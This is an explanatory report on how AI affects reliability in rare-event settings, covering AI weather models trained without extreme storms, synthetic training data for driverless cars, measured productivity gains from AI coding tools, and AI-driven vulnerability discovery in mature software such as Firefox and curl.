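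Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong tropical storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that learns from global weather between 1979 and 2015. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, a threshold that roughly captures storms of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data. As a check, they trained another version with a random quarter of the data removed but all the strong storms kept. They also trained one version that excluded strong storms only in the Western Pacific and another that excluded them only in the North Atlantic.

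The team trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested all 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The pressure in each storm fell below 970 hPa.

| Strong storms in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| All, with a quarter of the other data removed | About the same |
| None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
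| All except those in the test storm's own basin | Every storm strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

The version trained without strong storms did worst when a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data. It predicted that the storm would weaken. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 showed a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. Yet it matched the full version on global weather, storm paths and the strength of weaker storms. Its average score did not reveal the failure, and a good average score might not reveal a similar failure in a driving model.

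Keeping strong storms from other basins in the training data helped a lot. For three of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the model trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the model trained on all the data. But the storms had to work in the same way. The training data also contained many winter storms from outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, but they draw their energy from a different source and did not help with hurricanes.

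The same group found this pattern in newer models. In April 2024 a storm dropped about 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, nearly twice the maximum for that area in the training data. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained GraphCast with the rain from similar storms elsewhere capped at 30 mm, about Dubai's previous maximum (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, 2026). The retrained model predicted just over 30 mm for Dubai, although its wind forecast was still right. GraphCast had apparently learned about heavy rain from storms in other places. The group found no evidence that it could predict a stronger storm from weaker ones, although they don't rule out some ability to do so.

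A few examples in the training data aren't always enough either. For the five heaviest comparable rainstorms in the test period, GraphCast forecast 30 to 60 mm when at least 90 mm fell, even though its training data contained a storm with 126 mm. This is partly because these models tend to blur small, intense features.

AI forecasts of hurricanes have improved a great deal since FourCastNet. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also trained on a worldwide database of past storms. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were as accurate as those leading operational models issued a day or more later. But *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports that physics-based models are still better at forecasting record-breaking weather. The two results are consistent if AI models forecast even rare events well when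 their training data includes similar ones, but do much worse on events more extreme than any in that data.

An elephant on a Californian road would be new to Waymo's fleet, but, like the rain in Dubai, it has precedents elsewhere. Cameras have recorded many elephants, so a generator trained on general video has a good chance of producing a realistic one. An event that nobody has recorded is more like a Category 5 storm for a weather model trained without strong storms. The generator might produce a milder version of the event, and software trained on that version would then fail on the road even after passing a simulated test.

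### Can a generator go beyond its examples?

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from Texas in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. They trained a rainfall generator after removing the 96 stretches of data with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the beginning of each removed storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one. For a typical storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak intensity.

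This task was easier than FourCastNet's because the generator was instructed to produce something extreme. The training data could also still include short storms with very intense rain and long ones with lighter rain, so the generator may only have had to combine them. Tsao and colleagues still regard extrapolation as an open question. But for driving, combining familiar elements may matter most. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* ("Why do world models for self-driving get stuck at roadworks?"), a Chinese trade column by 具身研习社 (2026), makes this point about Waymo's construction-zone recall. It argues that roadworks must already have been in Waymo's training, and that new failures arise when familiar scenes combine with particular speeds, traffic and temporary signs.

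The strongest reason to doubt synthetic data is that there are far too many such combinations for engineers to list. Someone has to request each event, and people tend to think of exotic ones, such as elephants, before ordinary ones, such as an awkward arrangement of cones. Automatic variation helps only with the features someone has chosen to vary. For example, Ren and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their scene descriptions, but instructed it to change only the weather, surroundings or time of day.

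Engineers can partly get around this by specifying a bad outcome and having a program search for a way to reach it. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used an optimiser to make small changes to the initial weather. The optimiser found a version of Fiona that turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. A similar search could adjust a recorded drive until the car enters a closed lane, even if no one had thought of that layout.

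*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that systems that search for dangerous scenes can settle on physically impossible ones, and that doing better on these may not make real driving safer.

Generated scenes may also lack the detail that causes a failure. Detectors trained on synthetic images often do considerably worse on real ones, and *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes this to differences in factors such as lighting, texture and sensor characteristics. Cheng and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether their generated objects matched the reference images, and it classified 63% as matches, compared with 87% for real footage. Generated lidar data is harder to check. Ren and colleagues' generator reproduces how rain weakens lidar signals, presumably because it was trained on recordings made in rain, but Waymo is unlikely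 to have a real lidar recording of a tornado to compare with its simulated one.

How much realism matters in synthetic data depends on the fault. If a car doesn't recognise a reflective cone at night, synthetic cones have to reflect light and laser pulses as real ones do. If it recognises the closed lane but gives too much weight to avoiding something else, a rough picture with the right layout may be enough to correct it. Waymo's June recall listed both kinds of fault, so training on synthetic closures could plausibly have fixed some of those failures but not others.

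### A test with unforeseen failures

The effect of synthetic training on the long tail as a whole depends mainly on the share of future failures it would prevent. Removing the same share of faults at every level of rarity would lower the constant c in the simple model of the tail. A fleet would then reach each reliability standard sooner, but each additional nine would still multiply the time required by the same factor.

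The time between successive nines of reliability shrinks only if generators keep improving. Suppose a fleet's total mileage doubles every year and the share of faults that synthetic training misses halves every year. The failure rate then falls fourfold a year, so each nine takes about 1.7 years instead of 3.3, a twofold speed-up. The underlying technology is moving quickly. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 in October, with more advanced physics and more natural human movement. But nobody has published figures showing that the missed share is falling, and the hurricane experiments suggest that it is larger for the rarest events.

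Existing driving studies can't measure this share, because the researchers chose the failure first and then generated examples of it. The studies show how well synthetic data help fix a known problem. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* notes that the field has no standard way to measure how much of the long tail synthetic data cover, how realistic the data are, or how they affect safety.

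The closest existing comparison is about places instead of rare events. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) trained detectors for one target area using different sets of images. The first detector scored 48.8% with real images from that area, 40.0% with real images from elsewhere, and 45.5% with synthetic images that included a reconstruction of the area. The synthetic images closed more than half of the gap between the two real-image scores. But a second detector scored 49.1% with the synthetic images, slightly worse than its 50.6% with real images from elsewhere, so whether synthetic images help may vary from one system to another.

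A company could run a similar test for rare events. Its engineers would generate their synthetic data by a fixed date. They would then train two copies of the driving software for equally long on the same real data, adding the synthetic events to only one copy's training data. Over the following months, the fleet would record unusual situations, and the company would run both copies on the recordings, simulating how other road users would have reacted to each copy's driving. If the copy trained without synthetic data failed in 40 of 200 situations and the other failed in 20, the difference would be too large to put down to chance. The company would also have to run both copies on ordinary drives to check whether the synthetic data had made performance there worse.

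The fleet could pick the situations by how unusual the sensor data are, or by whether nearby human drivers braked hard. It should not pick situations because its current software failed in them, since almost any other software would look better there.

Waymo already has the recordings it would need for a smaller trial. Engineers who had not seen this autumn's closed-lane incidents could generate synthetic lane closures and use them to retrain the June software. Waymo could then test the retrained software on the autumn closures, including those its cars handled correctly.

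## AI coding and research tools: how much they speed up output, releases and stability

The driverless-car records don't show which repairs AI helped with. Researchers have measured the effects of AI tools more directly in AI research and ordinary software, by comparing experiments, code changes and releases with and without them. They found large gains in writing code and much smaller ones in releasing it. It is harder to tell whether AI has made the released software fail less.

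### Choosing experiments

The fastest-growing gain is in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. A human expert or an AI model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for both. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the benchmark.

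Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the test, was 2.3 times as efficient as that benchmark (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. This efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The experiments ran one after another, so the ratio is close to a speed-up factor for research that spends most of its time waiting for experiments. The human experts also had an AI coder, so the ratio measures only the gain from letting AI make the research decisions.

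Reliability work would probably gain less. When models used their full 40 hours, their final score relative to the expert's doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The time they needed to match an expert's result was falling rapidly, but they were improving on that result much more slowly.

The tasks were also easy to check, since scoring usually took under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell by half or more, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Rare failures can't be scored quickly. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one, a team needs about 4,700 runs of each version, no matter how well it chose the change.

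In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment. Skipping repeats matters little when improvements are large, but an engineer who did so while working on rare failures would often keep a change that only looked better by luck.

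### Writing code

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran two randomised trials of AI coding tools. Experienced open-source developers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, in early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% longer. In the second, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less. These are speed-up factors of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both uncertainty ranges include a slowdown.

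The second trial probably understates the gain. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR considers the results unreliable as a measure of current tools.

Self-reports, by contrast, probably overstate the speedup. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Participants in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR (2026) also analysed transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated that AI cut the time for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. But people tend to give AI the tasks it is best at, so this is more of an upper limit. A speedup factor between 1.2 and 3 seems plausible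 for early 2026.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers for 28 months at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged into the product. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

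Part of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods gave an average gain since adoption of only about 15%, though they may attribute some of AI's effect to other changes at the company. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 lines to 61.

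### From code to releases

Writing a change is only part of getting it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-sharing site. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The gain from all the tools combined shrinks at each stage:

| Output | With AI tools, relative to without |
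|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. More code is a poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and releasing it, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If code X and human effort H count equally, the output of a stage is

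(½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

With equal weights, doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The weights are illustrative, but the gain has a ceiling whatever they are.

Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs on four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose on most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any. The average new app therefore gets less use than before, so its rare faults have fewer chances to show up.

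For an established product with a steady number of users, 30% more releases also means about 23% less use of each version.

### Failures per change and failures per month

He and colleagues found no sign that the extra changes were worse than the old ones. They counted reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, often because it broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company.

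But that share measures failures per change, while the company's customers care more about failures per month. Using the model that gives their higher estimate for output, he and colleagues estimate that AI adoption raised each developer's monthly pull requests by 80% and monthly reverts by 40%. Reverts per change therefore fell by about 22%.

A made-up example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month and 5% of them cause a failure that users notice. AI then doubles the number of changes:

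| Situation | Changes per month | Share that fail | Failures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| With AI, same share failing | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| With AI, slightly higher share | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| With AI, half the share | 200 | 2.5% | 5 |
| With AI, one more nine | 200 | 0.25% | 0.5 |

If a team ships twice as many changes and 5% of them still fail, users who rely on the product as much as before run into twice as many failures. The team has to halve that share to keep the product as reliable as it was. To add a nine of reliability, which means cutting failures tenfold, it has to make each change 20 times less likely to fail.

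The example assumes that new changes cause all the failures, but some of the extra changes may remove old faults. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI adoption raised bug-fix pull requests 2.6-fold, which would take them from about 14% of all pull requests to about 20%. If most of those fixed long-standing bugs, customers could meet fewer failures overall, even with more bad changes each month. But the extra fixes may be partly work created by going faster, if most of them repaired new AI-written code.

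He and his colleagues couldn't settle this because they had no access to the company's bug reports. They did check whether developers opened more bug-fix pull requests in the week or two after merging an AI-written change. The developers did, but they also opened more pull requests for new features, by about the same amount, which suggests that they were busier overall rather than cleaning up after the AI.

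How quickly a team recovers from each failure matters too. If the team in the example goes from five failures a month to ten but fixes each in half an hour instead of an hour, users still lose five hours of service a month. This may be a good trade for a music service. Spotify more than doubled its monthly merged code changes with AI, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the company changed its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back bad releases. Fast recovery helps less when a failure causes harm that a rollback can't undo, such as a car crash or a wrong dose of medicine.

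### Surveys of failed changes

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveys software teams about how fast they deliver changes and how often those changes go wrong. It measures instability with two ratios. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident. Both measure failures per deployment, so a team that deploys twice as often with the same instability score has about twice as many failures a month.

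In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, TechTarget reports. The next survey, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), had nearly 5,000 respondents and found that AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability. The two surveys use different scales, so they don't show whether the effect on stability grew or shrank. But if teams deploy more often and a larger share of deployments fail, the number of failures per month rises.

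The surveys rely on what respondents say about their own teams, and teams that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways. The 2025 answers date from June and July, before the much stronger coding agents of 2026. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to teams producing more changes without strong automated tests and fast feedback. If that is right, better testing could remove much of it.

Some of the more dramatic figures are hard to reconcile. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a later DORA report on the returns from AI, says that incidents per pull request rose 242% while monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, their number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but other studies find that AI increases it. The two figures may come from different groups of teams. The post also gives a modelled rise in the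 change fail rate from 5% to 6%, which is much more believable. If the number of changes doubled, that rise would mean 2.4 times as many failures a month.

Most teams couldn't detect a rise in change failure rate from 5% to 6% in their own records. A reliable comparison would need about 8,000 changes from before AI and another 8,000 from after. At 200 changes a month, collecting the post-AI changes alone would take more than three years. DX, which sells engineering-measurement software, reports that many organisations' change failure rates now swing by 3 percentage points around a typical 4%. It says AI has amplified these swings, but an organisation with 160 changes in each period would often see swings that large by chance.

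The automated tests that run before release show some improvement. CircleCI, which runs such tests for software teams, reported in February 2026 that average throughput had risen 59%, almost all of it at the best-performing teams (Powell and Schmitt, 2026, *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*). The share of test runs that passed on teams' main code had fallen to a five-year low. By August the pass rate had recovered and developers were repairing broken code sooner, according to CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*). Most teams still weren't delivering software any faster. These figures cover more than 22 million test runs, but they count failures caught before release, and a higher pass rate could mean either better code or weaker tests.

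Studies with a proper comparison group tend to measure the code rather than its failures. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compares open-source projects that adopted coding agents with matched projects that didn't. One of its quality measures is the number of warnings from programs that inspect code without running it. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) assembles about 110,000 open-source pull requests, and He and colleagues cite it as evidence that developers rework agent-written code more than human-written code. Warnings and rework may be early signs of trouble, but many never lead to a failure that a user notices.

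### Which repairs get faster

These studies mostly measure the middle of the repair cycle, where engineers fix failures and check for regressions. METR's trials and the pull-request counts combine writing fixes with all other programming. TasteVal's tasks resemble the search for a fix when a quick test can show whether the fix worked. Reverts and DORA's failure rates show how well teams catch regressions that appear soon after release. None of these studies measures how long it takes to find a rare failure or to show that it has become rarer.

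At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The steady revert rate suggests that moving review to AI did not cause a sudden rise in obvious faults. But a revert happens only after someone notices a fault and traces it to a particular change. Most of the faults in IBM's old data were so rare that a typical user would encounter each one less than once in 1,000 years, and a new fault of that kind could easily stay hidden for the whole study.

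The main estimate from He and colleagues, a factor of 1.46, can also replace the tenfold engineering speed-up in the earlier illustration, where a nine took four months of engineering and six of waiting for exposure. The ten months would fall to 8.7, an overall speed-up of 1.14. A capability gain that takes nine months of engineering and one of waiting would speed up by a factor of 1.4. Neither speed-up is very large, because the measured effect of AI on engineering is still modest.

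None of these studies measures a safety-critical system. He and colleagues studied business software, where a bad change can usually be undone, and Demirer and colleagues studied public code on GitHub. An aircraft or medical-device team may spend far more of its time on testing and safety evidence, and a count of merged changes is a poor measure of how quickly it can finish that work.

He and colleagues found that AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, safety-critical products often stay in service for decades, so their engineers may get less help from AI in changing old code than these averages suggest. AI may help them more by searching that code for faults that no user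 has met yet.

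## AI bug hunting in mature software

AI tools can also address the long tail directly by searching existing software for faults that decades of use have not revealed. Since April 2026 they have found thousands of these faults in browsers, operating systems and widely used libraries. Some companies have kept up with the repairs, but volunteers maintain much of this software and have fixed only a small share of what AI has found.

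### Why software suits AI search

The faults that remain in an old program are mostly rare, because users have usually already run into the common ones and engineers have fixed them. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, is almost 30 years old and has about 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025) that its security flaws had been in the code for about eight years on average before anyone reported them.

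AI can read the code and find such a fault before it causes a failure. An AI agent looks for a place where something could go wrong, writes an input that should trigger the fault, and runs the program. If the program misuses its memory, a checking tool reports this immediately. Once an engineer has written a fix, running the same input again shows within minutes whether the fix works. This kind of search depends much less on how often ordinary users encounter the fault, although the rarest faults often require unusual combinations of conditions that are harder to think of.

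The test also runs the same code that users run, so unlike a driving simulator, it can't leave out the detail that causes a failure.

Running the code made a big difference to AI bug hunting at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that in early experiments, models such as GPT-4 read risky code without running it and raised too many false alarms to be practical. Later agents wrote and ran test cases, so they could dismiss any suspected bug they failed to reproduce.

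Most of these searches are for vulnerabilities, meaning faults an attacker could use. A vulnerability can be dangerous even if no ordinary user would ever run into it, because an attacker can deliberately create the unusual conditions that trigger it.

### A contest with planted faults

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test how much of this work AI could do alone. *SoK* (2026), a research analysis of the contest, describes how teams built fully autonomous systems to find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java programs. The organisers planted faults in the programs, so they knew how many there were to find.

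In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 planted faults and patched 43 of them, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA gives these results as 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The final's percentages imply 63 planted faults, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70, which would make the results 77% and 61%. With either total, the patches cut the number of planted faults about threefold, which would add roughly half a nine of reliability if all the faults were equally likely to cause trouble.

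Patching took 45 minutes on average. DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, but that figure counts each team's success separately, and a task could be as small as assessing a report. The whole round cost $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct faults. Eighteen of these were real faults that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. The systems produced 11 patches for the real faults in Java but none for those in C.

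The finalists then searched important open-source software for bonus payments and had found 83 real vulnerabilities by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### What Mythos found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software first. Anthropic (2026) said the model had already found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

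One of these faults, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, dated from 1998. The model also found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a video library. A thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings for under $20,000, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. People checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real vulnerabilities and 62% were high or critical.

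Mozilla has published the most detail. For Firefox 150, it fixed 271 bugs that Mythos had found, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The bugs came from many parts of the browser, and Mozilla's published examples include some that were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could have taken over Firefox with that bug alone. Most attacks need several bugs to get through the browser's layers of protection.

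In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in a widely used product, 14 to 21 times its 2025 rate of 20 to 30 a month. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort, so some of the increase came from extra labour. Mozilla also worked through a large stock of old bugs that month, and it may not be able to find that many every month.

### Better AI or more money?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found that Mythos was clearly better than earlier models at turning known vulnerabilities into attacks, but that its practical advantage in finding new ones was unclear. In April, the number of new high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations was 2.4 times the 2025 average, and in May it was 3.6 times. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and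 earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending.

The first Mythos scan of curl, which Stenberg described in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), supports this view. The scan turned up one minor vulnerability and four false positives. Other AI tools had already searched curl several times, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was finding anything more advanced than those tools had. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which faults are serious.

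To measure what AI adds, comparing it with human researchers on the same budget matters more than knowing which model found the faults. If Epoch AI is right, much of the speed-up was available before April to anyone willing to pay for it. Nobody seems to have run the comparison with human researchers, but $20,000 would pay for perhaps a month of a skilled person's time, and several dozen findings in OpenBSD would be remarkable for a month's work.

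### From findings to patches

Anthropic publishes running totals for its open-source findings. According to Anthropic (2026), they stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

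Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings directly to maintainers without the outside review. At least 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported.

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reports they had received from Anthropic. Earlier, on 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6% (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The share doubled, but the backlog tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Between the two dates, maintainers received around 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

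These totals probably understate somewhat how quickly maintainers repair faults, because they sometimes fix one without announcing it. The number of reports is also approximate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total was lower than October's because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

In May Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs they had received by then, and the average leaves out the bugs that were still unpatched. If most of those take months, the true average is much longer.

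In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds details so that attackers can't exploit a vulnerability before users have a fix. It does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders check later that it hasn't changed the description. But the fingerprints don't show how serious the unpublished findings are, so Schneier's objection still partly holds. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer after five months.

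Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, a product that finds vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Someone who finds a vulnerability in an open-source project has to write to maintainers they may not know, convince them that it is real, and wait until they have time to fix it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has since said it will shift its support from finding vulnerabilities towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

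A finished patch doesn't protect anyone until they install it. A large US power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library that it had found on a Windows machine. He couldn't, because another application had installed the library, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

### A difficult year for curl

During 2025 and early 2026, curl received so many plausible but worthless AI-written reports that the project stopped paying rewards for bugs on 1 February 2026. The quality of reports then improved abruptly. According to *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026), the share that described a confirmed vulnerability had reached 15% to 16% by April, slightly higher than before AI. In the same year, about 43% of reports described an ordinary bug, and roughly 40% described neither.

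Good reports take more work than bad ones. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For each one, the team has to check the claim and judge how serious it is. If the vulnerability is real, the team must also write a patch, work out when the fault entered the code, and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on this, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

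In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. They used the time to rest, review other people's contributions and polish neglected parts of the program. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 security fixes for the October release. At the end of October the project began handling minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help. This lets attackers see them earlier, which the team accepted because it could no longer keep up.

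On 5 November, curl received 45 reports at once from a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five were minor vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report had the correct behaviour backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

These results help explain how Anthropic's reviewers can confirm 94% of findings when curl confirms so few. Anthropic counts any real bug, even one that the maintainers don't plan to fix. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) were correct by that standard, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's. Many reports came with a suggested patch, but a person usually still had to work through a long report and write the fix.

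Stenberg also noticed that AI tends to find problems no user has run into. A search of the long tail should find such problems, but fixing them does little for everyday reliability, as with the rarest faults in the old IBM data.

Repairing such faults could make a program less reliable. Suppose a typical user would encounter a fault once in 5,000 years, and the fix has a 1% chance of introducing a new fault that the user would encounter once in five years. On average, the fix adds ten times as many failures as it removes. Tests would catch many of these regressions before release, and a security vulnerability may be worth fixing anyway. But maintainers may be right to leave an obscure bug alone if it poses no security risk.

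### Is the tail running out?

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all." Mozilla's engineers, however, wrote that they had not yet found every defect.

Stenberg proposed testing this by the age of vulnerabilities when they are found. If AI tools had found nearly all the old ones, only newly introduced ones would be left, so the average age of new finds should fall towards zero. In April neither the age of curl's vulnerabilities nor its number of bug fixes had started to fall.

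The number of new finds hasn't fallen either. As of mid-2025, curl's record for a single year was 24 vulnerabilities, set in 2016. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 for the year, about 50 of them since the end of May. In June, Epoch AI suggested that earlier tools seemed to have already found what Mythos could find in curl. But in September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner reported curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. A scan that finds very little is therefore weak evidence that few vulnerabilities remain, at least when better tools or longer searches may follow.

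Counts like these are hard to interpret because people are searching much harder. In the simple model of the tail, each tenfold increase in search effort turns up about the same number of new faults. If effort grows tenfold a year, the yearly number of finds can stay level for years, even though each find takes far more effort than before. To see whether the tail is running out, you would need to know how many faults each dollar of searching finds, and no project seems to publish this. Later counts will also be harder to compare with earlier ones, because curl now treats some very minor vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs.

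Another option is to compare two searches of the same code. If one finds n₁ faults, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the total number of faults is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the two searches find 40 and 30 faults. If they have 20 in common, there are probably about 60 in all, and the searches have found 50 of them. If they have only two in common, there are probably about 600. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Two similar AI models will tend to find and miss the same faults, so the estimate will tend to be too low. Comparing an AI search with one by people, or with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, would be better.

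### Proving that a fault is absent

Formal verification avoids the problem of not knowing which bugs a search has missed. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input. A program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

For example, take a loop that copies n items into a memory block with room for exactly n. The items are numbered from 0, and the loop runs while its counter i is less than n. The proof has to show that the program never writes outside the block:

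1. The counter starts at 0, so it is never negative at the start.
2. Each pass adds 1, so it never becomes negative later.
3. The program writes item i only after checking that i is less than n.

Every write therefore falls between 0 and n − 1, which is inside the block. Tests could only put an upper limit on the failure rate, but this proof covers every value of n, including sizes that nobody would think to test. (A real proof also has to show that the counter can't grow too large for the computer to store.)

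The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the labor required. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, finished proving its roughly 8,700 lines of C correct in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work that included building the tools. At the same rate, curl's 185,000 lines would take over 400 person-years.

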